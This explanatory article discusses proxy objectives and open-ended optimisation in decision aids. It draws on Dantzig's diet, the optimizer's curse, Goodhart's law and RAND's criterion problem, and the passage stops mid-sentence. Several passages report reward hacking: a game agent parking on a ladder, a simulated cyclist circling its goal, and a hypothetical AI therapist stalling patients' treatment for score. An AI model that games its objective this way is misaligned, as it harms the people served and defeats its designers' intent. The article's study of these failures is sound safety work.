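# Proxy objectives and limits on recommendations in AI decision aids with open-ended goals

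## What a decision aid optimises, and how an open-ended goal goes wrong

A decision aid is a system that recommends actions or plans to a person or body that then decides. For example, an airport's gate-assignment program proposes a gate for each arriving aircraft, and the ground staff accept or change it. Many decision aids optimise, meaning that they search a large number of possible plans, score each one and recommend the plan with the best score. This works well if the score covers everything that matters to the people who will live with the plan, but usually it does not. When the goal has the form "as much as possible" or "as little as possible", the best-scoring plan can be one that no sensible person would carry out.

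### Scores, limits and stand-ins

The method took its modern form in 1947, when the mathematician George Dantzig was trying to mechanise planning for the US Air Force. Wartime staff had drawn up plans by hand. The parts of a plan could be combined in many ways and nobody could compute the best one, so the people in charge made up ground rules for what a good plan should look like. Dantzig told Irv Lustig, in *Profile of George Dantzig*, that a big plan might involve hundreds of these rules, and that a typical one was to ask General Arnold which alternative he preferred. Dantzig replaced the rules with an objective function, which scores each possible plan or outcome, for example by the number of sorties a plan allows the air force to fly. A machine could then look for the best plan, but General Arnold's opinions could affect the answer only if they were in the mathematics from the start.

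Some of what a general cares about can go in as constraints. A constraint is a condition that every recommendation must meet, whatever its score: a diet, for instance, must supply at least 70 grams of protein a day. The feasible set is then all the plans that are possible and meet the constraints, so for a diet it is every basket of available foods with enough of each nutrient in it. Bassi (1976), in *The Diet Problem Revisited*, writes out the search for the cheapest such basket as

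$$\text{minimise } p_1x_1 + p_2x_2 + \dots + p_Nx_N$$

$$\text{subject to } a_{1j}x_1 + a_{2j}x_2 + \dots + a_{Nj}x_N \ge K_j \text{ for every nutrient } j,$$

where $x_i$ is the amount of food $i$, $p_i$ its price, $a_{ij}$ the quantity of nutrient $j$ in one unit of it, and $K_j$ the requirement. A problem of this shape, with a weighted sum to optimise and weighted sums as limits, is a linear program, and Dantzig's simplex method solves it. Each new constraint can only remove baskets from the feasible set, so it can never make the best basket cheaper. At 1975 prices Bassi's cheapest diet cost $139.14 a year with nine nutrients in the constraints and $159.58 with sixteen.

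An objective function should measure the true objective, which is what the people served actually want, including what nobody wrote down. In practice it nearly always measures a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give the example of a tool Amazon built to rate job applicants' résumés. The company wanted strong candidates, but the tool favoured résumés that resembled those of people Amazon had already hired. It therefore marked down phrases such as "women's chess club captain", and the engineers took several months to discover this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the general case as a partial specification of the user's goals. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, use separate notation for the two objectives, where $r^*$ scores outcomes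 as the designer would, $\hat{r}$ only approximates $r^*$, and the system picks the course of action that does best on $\hat{r}$.

### When is enough enough?

An open-ended goal, unlike a bounded one, has no level that counts as enough. In the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, a robot told to take out as much trash as possible always has a reason to look for more, whereas it can stop at three items if told to take out three. A bounded goal may also have several parts. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of buying ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges in any mixture, for at most one euro apiece. Every basket that meets these conditions is equally acceptable.

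A goal of "as little as possible" is also open-ended, though it is often tamer. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) points out that changing the sign turns any minimisation into a maximisation, yet the two tend to differ in practice. A quantity that cannot fall below zero has a natural stopping point when minimised, while most things that people want to maximise have no upper limit.

Writing a goal that stays bounded is harder than it looks. *task goal*, an article on the forum LessWrong, discusses the scene in Disney's "sorcerer's apprentice" where Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron and the broomstick floods the workshop. Even filling a cauldron becomes an open-ended goal if the broomstick chooses whatever makes a full cauldron most probable. It can never be quite certain that the cauldron is full, since its camera might be faulty or its memory corrupt, so one more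 bucket always raises the probability slightly. The article proposes accepting any plan with at least a 95% chance of filling the cauldron to at least 90%, so that extra effort beyond that gains nothing. This removes the incentive to go to extremes, but a plan that floods the workshop would still pass the test, so something else has to forbid it.

### A diet for nobody

In 1945 the economist George Stigler produced the first famous optimal diet, though nobody was meant to eat it. He asked how little a man could spend on food in a year and still get the recommended amounts of nine nutrients, choosing among 77 foods at August 1939 prices. He knew of no method for finding the exact minimum, so he removed every food that another food beat on all nutrients per dollar and tried combinations of the rest. He arrived at a diet of wheat flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and dried navy beans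 for $39.93 a year.

Two years later the problem served as a test of the simplex method. Dantzig (1990), in *The Diet Problem*, recalls that nine clerks with hand-operated desk calculators spent about 120 man-days on it and brought the figure down to $39.69, which was 24 cents a year less than Stigler's. The test was a great success for the new algorithm. It also shows how an open-ended goal can require more work after a practical need has been met, since Stigler's 1945 solution already provided an adequate diet for under $40.

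Stigler acknowledged what his objective left out. Professional dieticians' low-cost diets cost two or three times as much as his because, as he explained in a passage quoted by the blog Conversable Economist, dieticians allow for palatability, variety and the prestige of different foods. Of his own diets he wrote that "no one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone". Comparing them with a dietician's menu showed how much of even a frugal food budget goes on things other than nutrients. Collins's *The Stigler diet* reports that the later version, at wartime prices, included more than 700 pounds of wheat and pancake flour a year, but that did not matter for this comparison.

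### A diet for George Dantzig

In 1952 Dantzig left the Pentagon for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and some time afterwards his doctor told him to lose weight. He decided to work out a diet on RAND's computer, an IBM 701, and follow it himself. His colleague Ray Fulkerson thought this was crazy, because he believed models were solved for other people to follow the results.

Several things had to change from the Stigler version. Dantzig wanted more variety, so he had data for over 500 foods punched onto cards. He limited the diet to under 1,500 calories a day. And he had no interest in saving money. The trouble with diets, he reasoned, is that one is always hungry, so the thing to maximise was the feeling of being full. No table of foods has a column for that. After much thought he settled on the weight of a food minus the weight of the water in it, which at least keeps melon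 and lettuce from winning on bulk alone. In the notation above, with $w_i$ for the weight of a unit of food $i$, $h_i$ for its water and $c_i$ for its calories, the new problem was roughly

$$\text{maximise } \sum_i (w_i - h_i)\,x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i c_i x_i \le 1500$$

together with the nutritional requirements, which stayed in. The change of objective did more than it may seem to. Stigler's search pushed cost down towards the nutrient minimums, and the minimums held it up. Dantzig's search pushed dry weight upwards, away from the minimums, and the only ceiling over it was the one on calories.

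His wife Anne had agreed to cook whatever came out. On the first evening she rang at five to ask what to make, and he read her the list, which ended with 500 gallons of vinegar. She had found the earlier items a bit weird but conceivable.

The source table listed vinegar as a weak acid with zero water content, so every ounce of it counted as filling. Dantzig decided that vinegar was not a food and ran the program again. The next day's menu was plausible enough apart from 200 bouillon cubes. He tried four of them in a cup of hot water at breakfast and had to spit out what he called pure brine. When he asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt, the doctor replied that none was needed because most people had the sense not to eat too much. Dantzig capped the cubes at three a day, which by his account was the origin of upper bounds on variables in linear programming.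 The third menu included two pounds of bran. Anne doubted that he would survive eating that much and offered a couple of cupfuls, finely milled. He capped the bran, and the fourth menu replaced it with two pounds of blackstrap molasses but was otherwise almost identical.

At this point Anne had had enough. She told him she had been studying the menus and could use some of the ideas in them, but from now on he would be on her diet. He lost 22 pounds.

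Dantzig wrote this anecdote down nearly forty years after the event, and the numbers differ between versions. In the one he told Lustig, the vinegar came to a couple of gallons, he dissolved five bouillon cubes, and the limit on cubes was two. The smaller amount of vinegar is more believable, since 500 gallons could fit under 1,500 calories only if a gallon had three calories or fewer. But both versions agree on the order of events and the reasons for them, and the reasons are why the diet is worth remembering.

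### Three faults in one kitchen

The aid recommended vinegar because the table had the wrong figure for its water content. Subtracting water from weight was sound, and any other objective that used that column would have made the same error. Correcting that one number fixes the problem.

A correction of that kind would not have dealt with the bouillon, since the entry for bouillon cubes may have been accurate. The model lacked a limit on salt, which nobody had stated because the people who write nutritional guidelines write for readers who do not need to be told. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* uses its robot again to make the general point: someone who asks for all the trash to go in the garbage can does not want everything in the house to go in, even if that is the one sure way of getting all the trash. Much of any request goes unsaid, and the listener cannot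 fill in the rest however they like. A missing limit is also hard to look for. Dantzig could have checked each of his 500 foods against the source and found nothing wrong about salt.

The cap on bran limited the amount of bran but didn't change whatever had put it on the menu. As far as Dantzig could tell, molasses had much the same nutritional contents, so the best remaining plan was the old one with molasses replacing the bran that the cap ruled out. It is unclear how many more evenings this would have continued.

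The recommendations of bouillon, bran and molasses all came from using dry weight as a proxy for fullness, which is not the same thing. *Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI* (2026) lists the ways a formal objective can differ from the intention behind it: the objective omits a constraint or a trade-off, the metric fails to capture the goal, or the formal problem ignores the conditions of use. The missing limit on salt is an omitted constraint, and dry weight is a metric that fails to capture the goal. The vinegar recommendation fits none of these categories, so a badly chosen objective does not explain every strange recommendation.

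Dantzig's case harmed no one, which is typical of the recorded cases. Marklund and colleagues argue that very capable systems could do far worse, but they grant that most known examples are benign and that changing the objective typically resolves them. Dantzig's error was harmless because the menu was short, in plain English, and given to a woman who knew what a person could eat. Rudner and Toner worry more about faults that testing does not reveal, such as a video site's recommendations that keep some users watching by feeding them extremist material. A plan for a supply chain or a hospital may contain an error as absurd as the 500 gallons of vinegar, but on page ninety and under a heading that nobody recognises.

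### Four views of the remedy

People who agree on all this still hold four broad views about what to do. The first is that the objective should be improved whenever it goes wrong, so Dantzig should have kept working on his measure of fullness. The second is that certain kinds of recommendation should be ruled out whatever their score, as Dantzig did with his caps. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) proposes this for AI systems, which would first discard actions that break a constraint on, say, privacy or legality, and then optimise among the rest. The third is that asking for the most is the mistake, and the system should settle for enough or search less hard. The acceptable ranges of Dima and colleagues are based on this idea. The fourth, Anne Dantzig's, is that the machine should produce menus and a person who understands what a meal is should take the good ideas from them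 and decide what to have for dinner.

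## Why maximising an incomplete objective gives extreme recommendations

People who hold any of the four views can accept the same account of how searching for the best score goes wrong. Whatever the score leaves out tends to end up as low as it can go. An option scored too high by mistake is more likely to be chosen than one scored correctly. And if the score rewards steps towards a goal, the best-scoring plan may be to repeat one of those steps forever. These mechanisms are separate, but more than one can contribute to a single strange recommendation.

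### Why the cheapest diet has so few foods

Stigler had 77 foods to choose from, and his diet used five. Any linear program of this kind gives a similarly short menu, for a geometrical reason. With only two foods, each possible diet is a point on a graph, with the amount of one food on each axis. Each constraint restricts the diet to one side of a straight line, so the feasible set, the diets that meet every constraint, is a shape with straight edges and corners.

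The objective is a weighted sum, so it changes at a steady rate along a straight line, and if it gets worse in one direction it gets better in the opposite one. From any diet inside the shape, it is therefore possible to move without making the score worse. Continuing in the same direction eventually reaches a constraint, because food costs money and amounts cannot be negative. The diet is then on an edge. At least one of the two directions along the edge does not make the score worse either, and following it leads to a corner. So for every diet in the feasible set, some corner scores at least as well. The simplex method relies on this by moving from one corner to a better neighbour until no neighbour is better.

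The same argument works with 77 foods, where 77 constraints must hold exactly to fix a corner. Stigler's problem has nine nutrient requirements, and the remaining constraints are the 77 rules that no amount can be negative. At any corner, then, at least 68 of the 77 foods are at zero. With nine nutrient requirements, a corner never includes more than nine foods, however long the list. A diet with a little of everything, which is how most people eat, is a point well inside the shape, and nothing in the program favours it unless someone writes variety into the objective or the constraints.

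A corner is extreme in the mathematical sense, but it does harm only when the score leaves out something that matters. If cost and nutrients were all that mattered in a diet, the corner would be the best diet.

### What happens to whatever the score leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell built a model of this that does not depend on straight lines. They describe the state of the world by $L$ features, $s_1, \dots, s_L$, each of them something people want more of. Feature $i$ has a lower bound $b_i$, which is the worst it can get. The features compete for limited resources, so a cost function $C$ rises whenever any feature rises, and a state is possible only if its cost stays within a limit. The true objective $U$ also rises with every feature. The proxy objective $\tilde U$ rises with each feature it counts, but it counts only $J$ of them, where $J$ is smaller than $L$. If the counted features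 come first in the list, the system's problem is to

$$\text{maximise } \tilde U(s_1, \dots, s_J) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(s_1, \dots, s_L) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ s_i \ge b_i \text{ for every } i.$$

Their first theorem is that every uncounted feature is at its lower bound when the search settles with the proxy as high as possible. To prove this, suppose some uncounted feature $k$ were still above its lower bound $b_k$.

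1. Lower feature $k$ slightly, without going below $b_k$. The proxy score does not change, because the proxy does not count $k$.
2. The cost falls, because cost rises and falls with every feature. There is now some room under the limit.
3. Use that room to raise a counted feature $j$. The cost function has no jumps, so a small enough rise will fit.
4. The proxy score goes up, so the original state was not the proxy optimum after all.

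These steps don't use the true objective, so the uncounted feature falls to its lower bound whether it is trivial or what people care about most. Any search method that maximises the proxy gives the same result. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsurprising and remark that the final state "may not even be suboptimal", since the uncounted features may be worth giving up. Whether losing them does harm depends on further conditions, such as how low the lower bounds are.

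The proof depends most on its second step. If an uncounted feature uses no resources, or is a by-product of a counted one, lowering it frees no resources. For example, a bakery that maximises the number of loaves it sells will still make the street smell pleasant. The theorem applies where the counted and uncounted features draw on the same limited money, time, space or attention, as they do in most planning problems.

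The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a looser version in 2014, which the philosopher Sven Neth quotes in *Against Proxy Optimization*. Russell wrote that when the objective depends on only some of the variables, the optimiser "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Those values can be high as well as low, like the amount of salt in Dantzig's 200 bouillon cubes. The model covers this case if the feature is defined as freedom from salt, because a diet with that much salt has the minimum of that feature.

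Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that ranks posts for a website's users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true objective is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares is limited to 100 to represent users' limited attention and the limited space on a page. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the system's objective. As the system optimises, the true total rises at first, levels off and then falls below its starting value. The same happens whichever two of the four the designers include.

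If none of the four features can drop below zero, the true optimum sets each of them to 5, for a total of 20. A proxy that counts only two features sets those two to about 7.1 and the others to zero, for a total of 14.1. A proxy that counts three reaches a total of 17.3 but still leaves the omitted feature at zero.

### Happiness and beauty

Neth reduces the model to two features, which makes it possible to follow the whole path. Let $x$ be the amount of happiness in the world and $y$ the amount of beauty. Neither can fall below zero, and together they must satisfy

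$$2^x + 2^y \le 20.$$

Each additional unit of a feature requires twice the resources of the one before, because of the powers of two. The true objective is $x + y$, but the proxy is just $x$ because beauty, $y$, is hard to measure.

Since the two features cost the same and each gets dearer as it grows, the best total comes from having equal amounts. Then $2 \cdot 2^x = 20$, so $x = y = \log_2 10$, or about 3.32, and the true value is 6.64. The proxy optimum instead has $y = 0$. Beauty at zero still uses up $2^0 = 1$ of the budget, which leaves 19 for happiness, and $x = \log_2 19$, or about 4.25. The true value there is also 4.25. Between the two optima the trade goes like this:

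| Beauty ($y$) | Most happiness the limit allows ($x$, the proxy score) | True value ($x + y$) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

Giving up the last unit of beauty adds only 0.08 units of happiness. Nobody who valued both would make that trade, but the proxy gives no weight to beauty, so maximising the proxy means giving up beauty for any gain in happiness, however small.

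Whether using the proxy leaves the world worse off depends on where it started. From (3, 3), with a true value of 6, a little of the budget is unused, and raising happiness alone to 3.58 at first improves the world. Every step after that gives up beauty, and the true value ends at 4.25, well below where it began. From (2, 2), with a true value of 4, the same proxy leads to the same final state, which is slightly better than the start. So much of the budget was unused at (2, 2) that even a lopsided use of it was an improvement, and the loss of beauty was limited because beauty could not fall below zero.

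Neth's more familiar example is an academic department that measures its research by the number of papers it publishes. Counting papers may help at first, if people had been putting off writing up their work. But significant and original research takes time, which is limited, so the department ends up sending journals many variations on the same paper.

Neth distinguishes a proxy that counts only some of the right features from one that counts them all but gives them the wrong weights, and from one that counts something else because it usually correlates with what people want. Dantzig's measure of fullness, dry weight, was of the last kind. The theorem can cover correlated proxies too, because its proof requires only that the proxy rise with what it counts. If what people want competes for resources with what the proxy counts, a thorough search will drive what they want to its minimum.

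### The winner is probably overrated

Even if the objective leaves nothing out, the aid still has to estimate how each plan would turn out, and the estimates will contain errors. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that these errors are enough to make the chosen plan turn out worse than estimated, on average, even if each estimate taken alone is as likely to be too high as too low. The plan at the top of the list is there partly because it is good and partly because its estimate happened to err on the high side.

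The effect is easiest to see when all the options are equally good. If every option has a true value of zero, and each estimate adds a random error from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one, the highest estimate is the largest error. With ten options it averages 1.54, according to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, and with 100 it averages 2.51. With 1,000 options it averages about 3.2, so an aid that searches 1,000 worthless plans will recommend one with an estimated gain of about 3.2, on average, and a true gain of zero. The average grows slowly with the number of options. It stays below $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ for $n$ options and is only about 6.4 for ten billion.

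Real options differ in value, which reduces the disappointment. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options whose true values lie a fixed distance apart, again with errors of one unit. Their original paper understated the results because of a mistake in the simulation, and Smith and Winkler (2007) published the right figures in a correction:

| Gap between true values | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
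|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Disappointment is greatest when the options are equally good, and in that case it does not matter which one is chosen. So the optimiser's curse is primarily an error in the aid's estimate of how good its recommendation is, and the recommendation itself need not be bad.

Suppose the true values vary as much as the errors do, each with a standard deviation of one. The best-looking of ten options then has an average estimate of 2.2 and an average true value of 1.1. For the best-looking of 1,000, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3. The longer search finds a better option on average, but the estimate is too high by a wider margin. Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, which combines each estimate with what one would have expected of such an option beforehand. Here that means halving every estimate, which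 corrects the overstatement on average and leaves the ranking unchanged.

The ranking does change when some estimates are rougher than others. If ten familiar plans and ten novel ones are all equally good, but the typical error is 0.1 for the familiar plans and 1 for the novel ones, the best-looking familiar plan will be overestimated by about 0.15 and the best-looking novel plan by about 1.5. An uncorrected search will therefore nearly always recommend a novel plan. People usually have the least data about plans that nobody has tried, so a search for the highest estimate is biased towards strange plans. In Dantzig's case, a crude example, one badly wrong entry among 500 foods was enough to get vinegar recommended.

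### When the check shares the error

Halving the estimates works because the errors in the example are random and their size is known. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines aids that learn from past records, where it isn't safe to assume that errors are random or that their size is known. One case is a program that assigns refugees to cities so that as many as possible find work. The usual method trains a model to predict each person's chance of a job in each city, chooses the assignment with the best predictions, and then uses predictions again to estimate how much good the assignment would do. Published studies of refugee matching had reported employment gains of 22% to 75%.

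Bastani and colleagues built a simulation that closely resembled the real setting, except that no assignment could do better than a random one. The usual method still estimated a gain of around 60%.

One safeguard is to split the records in two, choose the assignment with a model trained on one half, and evaluate it with a model trained on the other. This deals with chance errors, because a fluke in one half is unlikely to recur in the other, but not with errors that both models share. Modern prediction methods use regularisation, which pulls estimates towards zero where data are thin, and two models of the same type will do this in the same places. The search then favours assignments whose gain the first model overestimates, and the second model overestimates it too. Bastani and colleagues constructed an example in which the false gain can be arbitrarily large even though the past assignments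 were random, the model is accurate on new records, and the evaluation uses split data.

They also collected 55 papers on data-driven decisions from the past decade of *Management Science*, the journal that had published Smith and Winkler's warning. All but two relied on this sort of evaluation. The aids in those papers may still be useful. After Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to the researchers behind the refugee studies, one group produced new estimates without using a predictive model, and these did establish gains. The earlier figures could not establish them, because a program that achieved nothing might have produced similar figures.

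### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it to control something. People now use "Goodhart's law" for almost any measure that fails after becoming a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that go by that name.

The optimizer's curse belongs to the variant of Goodhart's law that Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional. In the simplest case, the measure is $M = G + \text{noise}$, where $G$ is the true goal, so choosing a high $M$ selects for noise as well as for $G$. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of picking a basketball team on height alone. Very tall players are better than average, but the tallest person available is unlikely to be the best player. Manheim and Garrabrant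 regard this variant as the most fundamental because it affects every inexact measure, while Demski and Garrabrant think it is the easiest to overcome because Bayesian correction is available.

In the extremal variant, the measure tracks the goal well over the ordinary range but not beyond it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so its readings no longer match the damage as they did in weaker winds. Demski and Garrabrant find this more worrying than noise because the change can be sharp and come with little warning. An omitted feature adds regressional error if its influence looks like random scatter, and causes extremal error if it behaves differently at high values of the measure. Neth's example of happiness and beauty fits the extremal pattern. Both can grow while there is room in the budget, so past records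 might show them rising together, but once the budget is used up, one can grow only if the other shrinks.

Unlike the first two variants, which need only selection, the other two involve somebody acting on the world. Causal failure occurs when an intervention breaks the connection between measure and goal, as when a teacher raises pupils' marks by altering them. Adversarial failure requires another party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the story, which may not be true, that the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. This problem can arise with a decision aid as soon as the people it scores learn how the scoring works.

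The variants often occur together, and the classification cannot be used to tell which ones affect a given recommendation. It is useful because fixing one variant may not fix another. For example, better statistics will correct an inflated estimate but will not add beauty to an objective that counts only happiness.

### When a step towards the goal counts as the goal

An objective can also go wrong by rewarding too many things. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) considers a score that counts what people want but also gives a little credit for something that merely leads to it.

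Their example has three states. The common state gives a reward of 0. The instrumental goal is a useful but unpleasant step, with a reward of −1. The terminal goal is what people want, with a large reward $M$. At each step the system either moves or stays. A move from the common state succeeds only with a small probability $\epsilon$, so reaching the instrumental goal takes $1/\epsilon$ attempts on average. From there a move leads straight to the terminal goal, after which the system returns to the common state. The best policy is the one with the highest average reward per step.

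Suppose $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 1/100$. A full circuit takes 102 steps on average: 100 in the common state and one in each of the others. The true reward for a circuit is $100 - 1 = 99$, which comes to

$$\frac{99}{102} \approx 0.97 \text{ per step.}$$

Now suppose the proxy matches the true reward everywhere except at the instrumental goal, where it gives $M/20$, or 5, instead of −1. The circuit scores 105 on the proxy, or about 1.03 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal scores 5 per step. The policy that maximises the proxy therefore goes to the instrumental goal and stays there forever. Its true average reward is −1, the lowest of any policy in this world.

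A smaller bonus is enough. With these numbers, staying put earns more than pursuing the goal as soon as the proxy reward for the intermediate step exceeds 0.99, about a hundredth of the reward for the goal. This is because the system can collect the reward for the step at every moment, but the reward for the goal only once every 102 moments.

For the general case, Marklund and colleagues measure how far a proxy $\hat r$ confuses the true reward $r$ of a state with its value $V_*$, meaning the reward that can be expected to follow from being there, compared with the average. They write

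$$c\,\hat r + k = (1 - \beta)\, r + \beta V_*,$$

where $c$ (a positive number) and $k$ only change the scale. A proxy with $\beta = 0$ would have no confusion, and one with $\beta = 1$ scores states entirely by where they lead. Fix any minimum level of confusion above zero, however slight. Once $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough, the best policy by the proxy always has a true average reward of −1.

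They prove this only for the three-state world, but they expect the same problem wherever the real goal is hard to return to and some useful step towards it is easy to repeat but gives low reward in itself. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained a system to play *Montezuma's Revenge* using a score learned from human judgements. The player has to use a ladder to get a key and complete the level, which ends the game and leaves nothing more to earn. The system climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for getting closer to its destination, and it learned to circle the destination at varying distances without arriving.

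In the cyclist's case, the designers deliberately gave credit for progress. Programmers often do this because a system rewarded only for reaching the goal learns slowly. Credit for progress can also enter the objective unintentionally, when the system infers its objective from people's choices. Marklund and colleagues imagine a woman named Alice who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. A common method of learning objectives from choices treats every choice as evidence of immediate reward, so it would infer that Alice enjoys vegetables. If people choose partly for later benefits, the method can score each state by its value instead of its reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that in the simplest setting, where people compare single steps from the same starting point, this happens even with unlimited data.

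Marklund and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an AI therapist. Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder may begin by resisting a compulsion for a minute, then for longer periods until they can do without it. If the system learned its objective from the choices of professional therapists, a minute's resistance would probably raise its score, since good therapists aim for that early on. A cured patient stops coming and adds nothing more to the score, so the highest-scoring policy might be to keep the patient practising one-minute abstentions indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that a responsible company would notice this and correct the score, but the corrected system might then repeat some other early stage of treatment.

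## First view: choose the objective better and keep revising it

If a company found that its AI therapist was keeping patients at one-minute exercises, it would change the score. People who hold the first view think this is the right response to nearly every bad recommendation, and the record so far supports them. Dantzig's diet improved each time he amended the problem, and even Marklund and colleagues grant that changing the objective usually works. People who hold this view consider choosing the objective the analyst's main skill, but think analysts seldom treat it as a skill. The economists who first argued this worked at RAND, where they had seen a study that took years fail for lack of that skill.

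### The criterion problem

RAND began in December 1945 as an Army Air Forces project, set up at the wish of General Arnold, whose preferences had once settled the planners' questions. Its economists, led by Charles Hitch, used the word "criterion" for the test by which an analyst picks one alternative over another. McKean (1953), in *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research*, explains that a criterion is usually a stand-in, which is now called a proxy objective. A machinery firm choosing how to deliver parts wants profit, but nobody can trace how each delivery method affects it, so the firm's researchers look for the cheapest way to deliver within 48 hours.

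McKean illustrates a bad proxy with a story about a motorcycle policeman outside Chicago, who was closing in on a speeding motorist and judging his own speed by the gap between them. When the motorist sped away at 120 miles an hour, the policeman concluded that his motorcycle had stopped and got off to check it.

Hitch called the choice of test "the criterion problem". Hitch (1953), in *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, complained that analysts usually solved it by taking the first plausible function they thought of, or by trying several and compromising among the answers. He wrote that an exact calculation with the wrong criterion answers the wrong question. Hitch (1956), in *Professor Koopman on Fallacies*, added that in his experience a study's results depended far more on the criterion than on the mathematical model, but that analysts debated the model instead. He suspected that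 they avoided discussing the criterion because it involved value judgements, which they did not consider science. Some let the customer pick the criterion, while others had the computer optimise for every criterion they could think of and then took a sort of majority vote.

In comments on a talk by Professor Koopman, Hitch examined one of Koopman's examples, in which warships screen a convoy from submarines. The suggested criterion scored each formation by its chance of keeping submarines out. Hitch pointed out that the best way to keep them out is probably to leave all the ships in harbour. If a constraint forbids this, the next best choice is an extremely dense screen, which means few screens, and perhaps too few to move enough shipping across the Atlantic. Another constraint might fix that, but Hitch warned against criteria that "have to be repeatedly hedged by constraints". The purpose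 of the screen was to get supplies across the ocean, and a criterion that measured this would have needed fewer constraints.

Dantzig, who capped the bran and got molasses, could have used the advice.

### The best bomber for a single raid

The study that went wrong was the Strategic Bombing Systems Analysis of 1950, known as R-173. Watts (2017) tells its history in detail in *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments*. It began in 1946, when the mathematician Warren Weaver proposed a mathematical science of warfare that would rank weapons and tactics by their "military worth", the excess of their return over their cost. The following year RAND recruited Edwin Paxson, who shared Weaver's hope for such a science, to work out a single atomic attack on Soviet industry in full.

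Paxson's team tried to put every part of the attack into equations. The aircraft's shape, weight and engines alone seemed likely to need well over a hundred equations. A model of duels between bombers and fighters gave the fighter a 60% chance of a kill from a position where the actual rate in the Second World War had been 2%. By 1949 the work had no end in sight. That June the Air Force asked RAND what diameter a new atomic bomb should have, and RAND's director, Frank Collbohm, used the request to press Paxson for a result.

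Paxson then narrowed the question. Suppose the Air Force has a fixed amount of fissile material and a fixed sum of money to buy, run and maintain a bomber force for four years. Which bombs and which aircraft will do the most damage in the first strike? The answer appeared in March 1950, after the team had compared some 400,000 combinations of bomb and bomber. They judged the bombers by three ratios:

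- damage done for a fixed cost, ignoring losses
- damage done per pound of aircraft lost
- damage done per aircrew lost

Turboprops, which drive a propeller with a turbine and were cheaper than jets, came out best on all three ratios. The best weight for the bomber was about 107,000 pounds on the ratios for cost and for pounds of aircraft, and about 170,000 pounds on the ratio for aircrews. The recommended aircraft had good range, cost little, and performed just well enough to bomb the Soviet Union's main industries once.

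General George Kenney, at the Air Force's Air University, wrote to the chief of staff in dismay at these "budget" bombers and had his own staff critique the study. They objected that it assumed small budgets, and that jets would be more efficient with more money. They also objected that R-173 covered only one strike and gave no value to bombers that returned and could fly again. The staff thought a study of several strikes would probably favour the jet.

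The Air Force refused the recommendation. It had already settled on the design of the jet-powered B-52 in October 1948 and ordered 87 B-47 jet bombers the next month. Watts thinks the Air Force was right, and notes that 76 of the B-52s built in 1961 and 1962 were still in the inventory when he wrote.

That verdict relies partly on hindsight. President Truman's proposed budget for the fiscal year 1950 held defence to $14.3 billion, so planning for cheap bombers was not foolish. Then North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and by the fiscal year 1952 the defence budget exceeded $60 billion. The Air Force also had an interest in defending jets it had already ordered. But the missing value for surviving aircraft is harder to excuse, because the analysts could have asked what the bombers would do after the raid without foreseeing the Korean War. The score left out an aircraft's usefulness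 after the raid, so the search found aircraft that had very little, as we would expect from the minimisation theorem.

On the first view, the remedy for the failure was to count later strikes, and RAND did follow R-173 with a study of multiple strikes. A corrected criterion might still not have led Paxson to the jet, because the small budget was an assumption about the world that changing the criterion would not have removed.

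### What a ratio hides

Some RAND economists objected more generally to R-173's method. In January 1951 Hitch and five colleagues circulated the paper *What Is the Best System?*, which Watts regards as the earliest statement of the criterion problem. They argued that maximising the ratio of one physical output to one physical input will normally select a wasteful system. Repeatedly doubling one input rarely keeps doubling the output, and a system that gets the most out of one scarce resource, such as pounds of aircraft, tends to waste the others.

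Hitch and McKean (1960), in *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age*, gave the criterion problem a chapter, and the error at the top of their list was to overlook the absolute size of a gain or a cost. McKean later illustrated it with two bombing systems:

| System | Targets destroyed | Cost | Targets per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, already on hand | 10 | $1 billion | 10 |
| New | 200 | $50 billion | 4 |

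The old system has a much better ratio, but it might, as McKean put it, "merely invite and lose a war inexpensively". The ratio doesn't account for how many targets the force needs to destroy, so the force can end up at whatever size gives the best ratio.

With diminishing returns the drift goes one way. Suppose damage grows with the square root of spending $C$. Then the ratio is

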